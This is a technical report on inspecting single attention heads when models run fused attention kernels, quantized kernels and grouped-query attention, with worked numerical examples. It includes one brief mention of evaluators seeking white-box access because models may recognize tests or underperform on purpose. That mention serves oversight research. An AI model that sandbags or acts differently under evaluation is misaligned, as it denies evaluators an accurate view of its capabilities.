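# Access to individual attention heads under fused kernels, grouped-query attention and latent attention

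## Attention heads and what an interface is asked to show

A large language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Most such models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. One part of each layer processes each token separately, while the other part, attention, moves information between tokens through several parallel units called attention heads.

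Researchers who want to know how a model arrives at an answer often study individual attention heads. They look at which earlier tokens a head attends to, what it passes on, and how the answer changes when they switch it off. Whether they can do this depends a good deal on the software that runs the model, because fast attention code discards most of the intermediate values.

### How one head works

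A head uses three weight matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. (In newer models such as Llama 3.1, several heads share one set of keys and values.) Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token would be useful at this point, the key encodes what sort of token this is, and the value is the material the head copies onward. With one row per token, the queries, keys and values form three tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and the head computes

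$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives the attention scores. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave softmax with almost no gradient to train on. In models that generate text, a mask then sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on what comes after it. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which makes the weights in a row add up to one. The table of weights for one head, with a row per query token and a column per token read, is its attention pattern.

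Take the three tokens "Aunt Sally Aunt" and an invented head with $d_k=4$. Suppose the last token's query is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the three keys are (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The dot products are 2, 4 and 0. Halving them, since $\sqrt{4}=2$, gives scores of 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, with a total of 11.107, so the weights come to 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If the query for "Sally" is (0, 2, 0, 0), the whole pattern looks like this:

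| Query token | "Aunt" (1st) | "Sally" | "Aunt" (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (1st) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sally" | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| "Aunt" (2nd) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

If the values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the head output for the last token is their weighted sum, (0.335, 1.420).

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, the output projection $W^O$. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of $W^O$ and adding the products. Nobody can tell from the sum alone which head contributed what.

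Terminology varies, which causes confusion. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "attention score" for the weights after softmax, and its "head output" includes the head's slice of the projection. This report uses "score" for the number before softmax and "head output" for the vector before the projection.

### Prefill, decode and two kinds of memory

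A model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, which gives every head a pattern of *N* rows for a prompt of *N* tokens. It then produces new tokens one at a time, in a phase called decode, and each step adds one row. To avoid repeating work, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. At the third token of the example, it would compute one new query, key and value, and fetch the other two keys and values from the cache. It does not keep old queries, because no later token needs them. The cache is therefore enough to compute attention for a new token, but recovering earlier rows of the pattern afterwards requires obtaining their queries again.

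A GPU has a large, slow main memory and small, fast memories on the chip next to the arithmetic units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, while its on-chip memory holds 192 kilobytes for each of 108 processors and moves an estimated 19 terabytes per second. A GPU program, or kernel, loads its inputs from main memory, computes on the chip and writes its results back.

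Plain "eager" attention runs in three steps. First, it computes the scores and writes them to main memory. Next, it reads them back, applies softmax and writes the pattern. Finally, it reads the pattern, multiplies it by the values and writes the head output. Engineers say this code "materializes" the scores and the pattern, meaning it puts them where other code can read them. Interpretability tools depend on this because they usually use hooks, which are functions attached to named points in the model and can only catch values that pass through those points.

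The memory needed to store the attention pattern grows quickly with the number of tokens. In Dao and colleagues' GPT-2 example, with 1,024 tokens and 64 output numbers per token for each head, the pattern is already 16 times the size of the head output. At 131,072 tokens, one head's pattern has about 17 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by doing all the steps in one program and never storing the pattern. *GatedFWA* (2025), a paper on a related attention design, calls FlashAttention the default across modern language-model software. Newer chips still work this way. *MpFA* (2026) describes NVIDIA's data-center Blackwell GPUs as keeping scores and weights in a dedicated on-chip "tensor memory" and sending only the final results back to main memory.

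### Why people look at single heads

Induction heads are the standard example of a head whose function people can describe. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to produce that token next (copying). The invented head above does the prefix matching when it attends mostly to "Sally" at the second "Aunt". For this to work, a head in an earlier layer must first copy the information that "Aunt" came just before into the vector for "Sally", so that the key for "Sally" matches the query at the second "Aunt".

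Checking a head for prefix matching requires its attention pattern, and checking it for copying requires its output and the weights that carry that output onward. Testing whether the heads matter also requires removing them, which Olsson and colleagues did more than 50,000 times across 34 models. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning (better prediction later in a text because of what came earlier) as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test in somewhat larger models. Zeroing the outputs of all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of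 randomly chosen other heads did little harm to any of these models. The task was artificial, and the models are small by current standards.

A pattern shows where a head reads without showing why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up that question at Anthropic. They first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few "features", directions to which people can often attach a meaning. Leaving aside the scaling, a score is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors at the query and key tokens and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Replacing both vectors by their features gives

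$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,f_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

with $a_i$ and $b_j$ the strengths of features $f_i$ and $f_j$ at the two tokens. Each term is one pair of features and its share of the score, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size and read off the largest.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentioned an Aunt Sally and later broke off after the word "Aunt", and the model filled in "Sally". The attention scores of the heads responsible came largely from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on the key side of these heads, which made up roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. They acknowledge that explaining one score does not explain the attention pattern,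 because each weight depends on every score in its row, and that finding out why a head did *not* attend to some other token still takes manual inspection.

The single head may also be the wrong unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement attention layer in which each feature could draw on several heads. When they limited each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They treat this as moderate evidence that models spread attention features across heads. If that is right, a tool that can show only one or two heads at a time will miss much of what happens in attention.

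An attention pattern alone does not prove what caused an output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which drastically different patterns led to identical predictions, and others in which removing heads with high attention weights caused almost no loss of performance. Establishing cause requires an intervention, such as removing the head and measuring what changes.

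### Four different requests

"Access to attention heads" can mean any of four things, and a tool that supports one of them need not support the rest.

1. Read the pattern. This is the *N*-by-*N* table in prefill, or one new row per token in decode. It exists only between softmax and the multiplication by the values, so a hook can catch it only if the code materializes it.
2. Read the head output. This is much smaller, and eager and fused code both normally write it to main memory for the output projection to pick up. A hook on the attention layer as a whole comes too late, since it catches the sum over all heads.
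3. Change the pattern or the head output while the model runs, so that everything downstream uses the altered value.
4. Read the head's weights, meaning its slices of the query, key, value and output matrices. This requires no run of the model, only the weights themselves.

Reading the head output is no substitute for reading the pattern. Sixty-four numbers do not in general determine 1,024 weights.

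Changes need care because edits that sound alike give different results. Suppose a researcher wants to stop the last token of the example from attending to "Sally". Setting the score to minus infinity before softmax raises the other two weights so that they sum to 1, and the head output becomes (1.000, 0.269). Setting the weight to zero after softmax leaves the other weights unchanged and gives (0.335, 0.090). Zeroing the whole head output gives (0, 0), which also removes the contribution of the two "Aunt" tokens. With a fused kernel, the edit after softmax requires rewriting the kernel, but the head output is still easy to overwrite once the kernel has finished.

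One experiment by Kamath and colleagues used all four kinds of access. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found one group of heads that responds when a statement fits and another that responds when it does not. They read both groups' attention patterns, then shifted them by altering the features that fed the queries, which flipped the model's "Yes" to "No". Rescaling the output of even one of these heads could also flip the answer. The weights supported the same distinction without any prompt, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ skewed positive in the first group and negative in the second.

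Anthropic's researchers could do this because they hold the model's weights. People without the weights, including most outside evaluators of leading commercial models, get only what the interface returns. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, but not examine activations, gradients or weights. They classify observing some internal activations as grey-box access and full access to view and change internal states as white-box access, and they list attention heads among the things white-box access would let evaluators inspect. They also point out that a company can offer some of these tools through an API while keeping the parameters on its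 own servers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) for intermediate activations by default wherever evaluators have reason to suspect that a model recognizes tests or underperforms on purpose. In November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

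### Speed and fidelity

Even for people who have the weights, exposing a head slows the model and takes up GPU memory that could otherwise hold a longer prompt or more users' requests. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs at two to three times the speed of standard PyTorch attention. Going back to eager code to see the attention pattern therefore slows the attention step by roughly that factor. The model as a whole slows down less, since attention is only part of its computation.

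The other concern is fidelity, meaning how closely an exposed value matches the one the model used in its normal fast run. FlashAttention is "exact" in that it evaluates the same formula as standard attention, without approximation, but a correct recomputation can still give slightly different values. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 at once gives 258. Kernels usually keep their running sums in a more precise format, and the discrepancies in practice are far smaller than this, but two correct programs will still seldom agree to the last digit.

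The gap can widen when the fast run uses 8-bit numbers, as some newer kernels do. Recomputing the pattern at higher precision then evaluates the formula more accurately but reproduces what the model did less faithfully. The difference is often too small to matter, but during decode it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. After that, the slow and fast runs process different text.

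## FlashAttention: a kernel that never stores the attention pattern

Softmax makes attention hard to fuse into one kernel. The denominator of every weight is a sum over the whole row, so a program seems to need all the scores in a row before it can finish any weight, and the rows of a long prompt do not fit on the chip. At 16,384 tokens and four bytes per score, one head's scores for 128 queries take up 8 megabytes, while a processor on the A100 has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. Bikshandi and Shah (2023), in *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion*, knew of no published attempt to write attention as a single kernel before FlashAttention in 2022.

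FlashAttention works through each row in pieces and corrects its earlier results as it goes. Milakov and Gimelshein had described this technique, online softmax, in 2018. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) rearranged the steps into the form below, which later versions build on.

### The forward pass

The kernel divides the queries, keys and values into blocks, or "tiles", of typically 64 or 128 tokens. A group of GPU threads takes one block of queries for one head and goes through the blocks of keys and values in turn, while other groups do the same for other queries and other heads. For each query the threads keep three running quantities on the chip: the largest score so far (*m*), a sum of exponentials (ℓ) and an unfinished head output (*o*). At the start, *m* is minus infinity and the other two are zero. For each block of keys, the threads do the following:

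1. Load the keys and compute the query's score $s_j$ with each of them.
2. Set $m'$ to the larger of *m* and the highest new score.
3. Compute a partial weight $p_j=e^{s_j-m'}$ for each key in the block.
4. Load the values, then update the sum and the output:

$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,\ell+\sum_j p_j,\qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,o+\sum_j p_j v_j$$

Then $m'$ replaces *m*, and the next block begins. After the last block, the threads divide *o* by ℓ and write the result to main memory.

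Subtracting the maximum prevents overflow, since $e^{89}$ is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the weights do not change. The true maximum is known only at the end of the row, so until then the kernel subtracts the largest score so far, $m$. When it finds a larger score, $m'$, it multiplies the old results by $e^{m-m'}$, because $e^{s-m}\,e^{m-m'}=e^{s-m'}$. At the end, $m$ is the maximum of the whole row, $o$ equals $\sum_j e^{s_j-m}v_j$ and $\ell$ equals $\sum_j e^{s_j-m}$, with both sums taken over the whole row, so $o/\ell$ is the ordinary softmax output.

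In a model that generates text, the kernel can skip any block whose keys all come later than its queries. For long prompts, that is about half the blocks, and Dao measured a speedup of 1.7 to 1.8 times from skipping them.

### One row in numbers

The last token of "Aunt Sally Aunt" had scores of 1, 2 and 0 with the three keys, and the values were (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Suppose the first block holds only the first "Aunt" and the second block holds the other two tokens.

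| After block | Scores in block | *m* | Partial weights | ℓ | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Aunt" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2: "Sally", "Aunt" | 2, 0 | 2 | 1, 0.135 | 1.503 | (0.503, 2.135) |

In the second block the maximum rises from 1 to 2, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by $e^{1-2}=0.368$. The new sum is 0.368 + 1 + 0.135 = 1.503. The new output is 0.368 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) + 0.135 × (1, 1) = (0.503, 2.135). Dividing by 1.503 gives (0.335, 1.42), which is what ordinary softmax gave for the same row.

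### Why nobody can read the weights out

The first "Aunt" in this row has a weight of 0.245, but the kernel never computed that number. It computed a partial weight of 1, multiplied it into *o* and discarded it. It applied the later corrections (the factor of 0.368 and the division by 1.503) to *o*, which by then also contained the other tokens. "Sally" also had a partial weight of 1, and its true weight is 0.665. Neither 0.245 nor 0.665 was in the chip's memory at any point in the forward pass.

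The partial weights are also short-lived. Bikshandi and Shah's kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper chips keeps the scores and the unfinished output in registers, the small stores that belong to individual threads. On the newer Blackwell chips, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scores' space in tensor memory for the partial weights. A Python hook can run only before the kernel starts, when these values don't exist yet, or after it finishes, when they are gone.

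Someone could rewrite the kernel so that it saved every block of partial weights together with the maximum in force at the time, and correct them afterwards. It would then write one number per query-key pair to main memory, which is the traffic the kernel exists to avoid. (FlashInspect, a modified kernel that a later section covers, keeps only the large weights.)

### How much memory the patterns would take

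Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 query heads each. On a prompt of 16,384 tokens, each head's attention pattern has 16,384² (about 268 million) entries. At two bytes per entry, that is 537 megabytes for a head, 17 gigabytes for a layer and 550 gigabytes for the model.

| Prompt tokens | Pattern, one head | Patterns, one layer | Patterns, all layers | Head outputs, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
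| 1,024 | 2.1 MB | 67 MB | 2.1 GB | 0.27 GB |
| 16,384 | 537 MB | 17 GB | 550 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 131,072 | 34 GB | 1.1 TB | 35 TB | 34 GB |

Switching to eager attention means storing these tables again. If the software discards each layer's patterns before starting the next layer, the run needs memory for only one layer's patterns at a time, which is still 17 gigabytes at 16,384 tokens. Keeping every layer's patterns takes the full 550 gigabytes. Nearly half the entries are zeros for tokens that come later, so leaving them out would reduce this to about 275 gigabytes, still several times the memory of an A100.

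Moving the tables also takes time. Dao and colleagues timed the attention step of GPT-2 medium in training, with prompts of 1,024 tokens. Standard attention moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from main memory and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds, although it did 13% more arithmetic. Its traffic still grows with the square of the prompt length, because the kernel rereads the keys and values for different queries. For a head with *N* tokens and vectors of length *d*, standard attention moves on the order of $Nd+N^2$ numbers and FlashAttention on the order of $N^2d^2/M$, where *M* is the size of the on-chip memory. FlashAttention moves far fewer numbers because $d^2$ is much smaller than *M* on real chips.

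FlashAttention still computes every score that the model needs, but the GPU then discards the numbers that a researcher would need to see the attention pattern.

### What goes in and what comes out

The kernel reads its inputs (the queries, keys and values) from main memory and writes its results there, so hooks can catch both. The main result is the output of every head, still separate. The FlashAttention-4 interface code on Hugging Face arranges this result by prompt, token and head, so a hook can read or overwrite one head's output by selecting its slice.

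The queries and keys passed to the kernel do not always give the model's attention scores. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that scores reflect how far apart two tokens are. If the model does this before calling the kernel, a hook on the kernel's inputs captures the rotated vectors, which can be used to compute the right scores. But the library's decode function can also apply the rotation inside the kernel, and then the hook captures vectors that have not yet been rotated. The kernel can also limit attention to a window of recent tokens, compress large scores ("softcapping") or add a penalty for distance. Anyone recomputing scores outside the kernel has to repeat whichever of these steps the kernel applies.

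The FlashAttention-4 interface also lets the caller supply two functions that run inside the kernel: `score_mod`, which changes scores before softmax, and `mask_mod`, which masks chosen positions. A researcher could use them to stop a head from attending to a particular token without giving up the fast kernel, but neither function can access the weights after softmax.

The kernel can produce one more result, the log-sum-exp. For query *i* it is

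$$L_i=\log\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}=m_i+\log \ell_i$$

where $m_i$ and $\ell_i$ are the final maximum and the final sum. It takes up one 32-bit number per head and query, or 67 megabytes for all of Llama 3.1 8B at 16,384 tokens. The FlashAttention-4 code allocates space for it only if the run needs gradients or the caller asks for it, with an option called `return_lse` or by passing in a buffer. Ordinary text generation does neither, so the number is usually missing unless someone changes the call. The description in the code is also wrong. It calls this result the "log softmax of the attention scores", which would be a full table, whereas the code allocates a single number for each row.

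### Recovering a weight

A softmax weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of exponentials for the row. That sum is $e^{L_i}$, so

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{L_i}}=e^{\,s_{ij}-L_i}$$

In the example, *L* is 2 + log 1.503 = 2.408. The three weights are $e^{1-2.408}=0.245$, $e^{2-2.408}=0.665$ and $e^{0-2.408}=0.090$, as before.

Given the log-sum-exp for a row, computing a single weight takes one dot product, which is 128 multiplications for Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, computing that weight requires the whole row of scores, because the softmax denominator is unknown. Some tests need only a few weights. For example, testing a head for prefix matching on a sequence of 8,192 random tokens that occurs twice in a row requires one weight for each token in the second half, the weight on the token that followed its earlier occurrence. That takes about 8,000 dot products per head,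 compared with 134 million for all the weights below the diagonal.

Computing a whole row of the attention pattern at 16,384 tokens takes about 2 million multiplications per head and reads 4 megabytes of keys. For all 1,024 heads, the weights for one query come to 34 megabytes. This takes little compute or memory and is often enough, since many questions concern only which tokens the model attends to when it produces one particular token.

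Computing all rows of the attention pattern is limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Computing every score for every head takes about 70 trillion operations, counting additions, which is roughly half the number in the original attention computation. An A100 at its theoretical peak would need a quarter of a second, but the results would take up 550 gigabytes. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Retrieving Attention Weights from scaled_dot_product_attention*, one user posted two lines of code that multiply queries by keys and apply softmax, and another found that the multiplication alone ran out of memory. The first user's code also has no causal mask, so anyone copying it for a language model would get weights on tokens that the model could not attend to.

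The precision of the recomputed scores also matters. Bikshandi and Shah's kernel multiplies 16-bit queries and keys but accumulates the scores in 32 bits. If the recomputation rounds its scores to bfloat16, a score near 20 is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.125. This can shift the score by up to 0.0625, which changes the attention weight by about 6%. Keeping the scores in 32 bits avoids this error.

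The weights recovered for a row should sum to one, because the kernel computed the log-sum-exp from the scores it actually used. If they sum to 0.8 or 1.3, the recomputation has left out a mask, a rotation or a scaling factor. This check doesn't work if softmax is applied afresh to the recomputed scores, because the rows then sum to one even when the scores are wrong.

### The backward pass uses the same formula

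Training also requires gradients, and computing them for attention requires the attention weights. Standard attention saves the pattern during the forward pass. FlashAttention instead saves the head outputs and one or two numbers per row, then recomputes the scores block by block during the backward pass. The 2022 version saved the maximum and the sum separately. FlashAttention-2 saves only the log-sum-exp $L$ and computes each weight from its score $s$ as $e^{s-L}$. Every training run with FlashAttention-2 therefore depends on the same formula that interpretability researchers can use to recover the pattern.

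The backward pass takes five matrix multiplications, compared with two in the forward pass, partly because of the recomputation. During the backward pass, the kernel computes the finished weights and the gradients of the loss with respect to them on the chip, one block at a time, then discards both. A researcher who wants to estimate a weight's importance from its gradient therefore has to recompute the gradients as well as the pattern.

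### The return_attn_probs option

The FlashAttention library, released by Dao and colleagues, has an option called `return_attn_probs`. According to the documentation, it returns the head outputs along with the log-sum-exp and a table called `S_dmask`, which has one entry for every pair of tokens in every head. The documentation says the option is for testing and that the table may not have the right scaling. It does not explain why, but judging from the algorithm, the reason may be that the kernel works with partial weights, each relative to the maximum score found so far, and never divides them by the final sum.

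The documented example also uses dropout, a training technique that randomly discards some of the attention weights, whereas people normally study a trained model with dropout off. The "dmask" in the name presumably stands for "dropout mask". The table is as large as any other full attention pattern, so it would take 17 gigabytes per layer on Llama 3.1 8B at 16,384 tokens. The low-level call has the same design, with a `return_softmax` switch and the same two results in Hugging Face's *fa2 compilable*, a third-party copy of the code.

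The meaning of `return_attn_probs` has changed between versions. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix Flash Attention 3 interface for new FA3 return format*, which records a repair to an image-generation library, newer releases of FlashAttention-3 return only the head outputs by default. Setting `return_attn_probs=True` adds the log-sum-exp, despite the option's name. In FlashAttention-4 the corresponding option is `return_lse`, and the interface has no option to return the attention pattern. In every version, the log-sum-exp is the useful output to request for interpretability work.

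### Which kernels people run now

In 2022, Dao and colleagues reported up to 7.6 times the speed of PyTorch's attention at the time, on GPT-2 with an A100, but the speed figures from that year are now out of date. FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of the original a year later and is still a usual choice on A100s. For instance, Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues (2025) use it on A100s as their reference for exact attention in *Block Sparse Flash Attention*. FlashAttention-3 is for Hopper chips such as the H100.

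FlashAttention-4, released in March 2026, is for data-center Blackwell chips. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated program search, describes it as state of the art on that hardware. Zadouri and colleagues measured up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, 71% of the theoretical maximum, and speeds up to 1.3 times those of NVIDIA's cuDNN library. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) reports 7.3% more throughput than FlashAttention-4 on average, but a 1.5% slower forward pass with a causal mask, the case that matters when a language model reads a prompt.

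All of these compute the same function, but their internal steps differ. FlashAttention-4 skips the rescaling step unless the rise in the maximum would change the exponentials by a factor of more than 256. In the small example, the maximum rose from 1 to 2, a factor of only 2.7, so the kernel would keep using 1 as its reference. The partial weights for "Sally" and the second "Aunt" would then be 2.718 and 0.368 instead of 1 and 0.135. The sum would be 4.086, but the final output would still be (0.335, 1.42) and the log-sum-exp would still be 2.408. Code that interprets partial weights would therefore need to know which reference the kernel used for each block.

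The number saved for the backward pass can vary between kernels. Stashuk and colleagues save the reciprocal of the softmax denominator instead of the log-sum-exp. The weight for a score *s* is then $r\,e^{s-c}$, where *r* is the saved reciprocal and *c* is the amount the kernel subtracted from the scores. A tool that treated *r* as a log-sum-exp would compute incorrect weights.

During decode, each prompt has only one new query per head, which may leave most of the GPU idle, so the FlashAttention-4 interface can split the keys among several processors. Each processor computes an output $o_k$ and a log-sum-exp $L_k$ for its share of the keys, and a second kernel combines them as $\sum_k e^{L_k-L}\,o_k$. If the caller doesn't set the number of splits, the software chooses it based on the number of prompts in the batch, so the last digits of the output for the same prompt can differ when the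 batch size changes.

### Kernels that approximate the weights

A kernel that runs in bfloat16 rounds its partial weights to 16 bits before multiplying them by the values, which changes each weight by at most about 0.4%. For example, the partial weight of 0.1353 for the second "Aunt" becomes 0.1357. FlashAttention-4 adds another approximation. Each processor on the B200 can compute only 16 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 8,192 matrix multiplication operations, so the kernel computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials in each row with a polynomial instead. Zadouri and colleagues tested a third-degree polynomial on 4 million inputs and found a largest error of 0.009%, far smaller than the rounding error that follows. For most purposes, then, a weight recovered in 32 bits is as good as the one the model used.

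Quantized kernels round much more coarsely, converting the queries, keys, values or weights to 8 bits or fewer because GPUs multiply such numbers faster. FlashAttention-3 supports an 8-bit format. The SageAttention series went from 8-bit integers to 4-bit floating-point numbers, mainly on consumer GPUs. *MpFA* uses 4 bits for queries and keys and 8 bits for values on data-center Blackwell chips, without retraining the model.

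*Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo, 2026) describes a kernel for AMD's chips that approximates softmax itself. The kernel replaces the exponential curve with straight lines between powers of two, then rounds the partial weights to 8, 6 or 4 bits. It computes the sum ℓ from the rounded weights because dividing by a more precise sum would bias the output.

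| Format | Speed relative to bfloat16 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.1× | 0.9984 |
| 6-bit | 2.8× | 0.9979 |
| 4-bit | 3.2× | 0.9787 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9787, two vectors of equal length differ by about a fifth of that length. At 0.9984, they differ by about 6%. These kernels are in production. AMD used them in a benchmark submission with a video-generation model, and Wu and colleagues found that the picture quality held up. That result is only weak evidence of how much 4-bit weights would degrade a language model.

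Such rounding changes the pattern in the running example only slightly. The 4-bit format has eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and a group of neighboring entries shares a scaling factor. The three partial weights relative to the final maximum are 0.368, 1 and 0.135. With a shared factor of ¼, they round to 0.375, 1 and 0.125, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.250, 0.667 and 0.083 instead of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. But any partial weight in this group below 0.0625 would round to zero, and that token would contribute nothing to the head's output. A pattern recomputed at full precision would still show a small positive weight there. To match what the model did, a tool has to repeat the kernel's rounding, including that of the queries and keys.

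Kernels that skip work raise a similar problem. Ohayon and colleagues compute all the scores, but when the highest score in a block falls below a threshold, their kernel leaves out that block's values and does not add its exponentials to the sum. Because the kernel has already computed the block's scores, this saves about half the work on that block. On Llama 3.1 8B it made the whole model up to 1.13 times as fast on a set of long-document tasks, with a 1.1% drop in accuracy. The kernel still stores a log-sum-exp, but only over the blocks it kept. For a token in a skipped block, $e^{s-L}$ therefore gives a positive weight even though the head's output does not include that token's value, and the recovered row sums to more than one.

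## Llama 3.1 and grouped-query attention: several heads, one set of keys and values

Fused kernels leave queries, keys, values and head outputs in main memory, where hooks can reach them. In the original transformer, each of these belonged to a single head. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so editing a key or value can affect all four.

The original design, multi-head attention, gives every head its own query, key and value weights. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all the heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compromise, grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values, called a KV head. A single group is equivalent to multi-query attention, and one group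 per query head is equivalent to multi-head attention. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads in each layer. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most models with downloadable weights, including the Mistral and Qwen families, now use grouped-query attention.

### What sharing saves

The KV cache holds one key and one value per token for each KV head. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 KV heads per layer, and each key or value is a vector of 128 two-byte numbers, so a token uses 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer, or 128 KiB over 32 layers. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 1.07 billion.) The table compares this with the cache size of the same model under the other two designs.

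| Design | KV heads per layer | Cache at 16,384 tokens | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 32 | 8 GiB | 64 GiB |
| Grouped-query (actual) | 8 | 2 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Multi-query | 1 | 0.25 GiB | 2 GiB |

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, give the same figure for Llama 3.1 8B in decimal units, 2.148 gigabytes at 16,384 tokens.

A smaller cache also speeds up decode, because the GPU has to read the whole cache for every new token. At the A100's 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, reading 2 GiB takes 1.1 to 1.4 milliseconds and reading 8 GiB takes 4.3 to 5.7. Ainslie and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and quality on T5-XXL, an older Google model. They converted it by averaging the key and value weights within each group and training a little further. Multi-head attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 points on summarization,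 translation and question answering. With eight groups the model took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, while multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

Sharing keys and values doesn't shrink the attention patterns. Llama 3.1 8B still computes 32 patterns per layer, with as many dot products as it would without sharing. At 16,384 tokens, one layer's patterns would take up 17 gigabytes, 256 times the size of that layer's keys and values. Without sharing, the ratio would be 64.

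### What belongs to a head and what belongs to the group

| Each query head has its own | The four heads in a group share |
|---|---|
| query weights and queries | key weights and keys |
| attention scores and log-sum-exp | value weights and values |
| attention pattern | entries in the KV cache |
| head output | |
| slice of the output projection | |

Three of the four requests from the first section therefore work as before. A researcher can read one head's attention pattern, read its output, or change either without altering the other heads in its group. The fourth request, reading a head's weights, returns query and output matrices that belong to that head alone, and key and value matrices that it shares with three other heads.

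Code that recomputes scores has to pair each query head with the right KV head. Counting from zero, query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, heads 4 to 7 use KV head 1, and so on. *LatentLLM* (2025) describes Llama 3's code as repeating each KV head's projection several times in a row to match the number of query heads. Copying the whole list of eight KV heads four times instead would produce tables of the right shape but pair 28 of the 32 query heads with the wrong keys. The check from the previous section would catch this error, because rows recovered with the log-sum-exp would no longer sum to one.

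### Same keys, different patterns

Suppose the invented head from the "Aunt Sally Aunt" example, now called head A, shares its keys and values with a head B. The keys are still (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Head A's query at the last token is (2, 0, 2, 0), and head B's is (0, 0, 0, 4). Head A's scores were 1, 2 and 0, and head B's are 2, 0 and 2.

| Last token's row | "Aunt" (1st) | "Sally" | "Aunt" (2nd) | Head output |
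|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | (0.335, 1.420) |
| Head B | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | (0.937, 0.595) |

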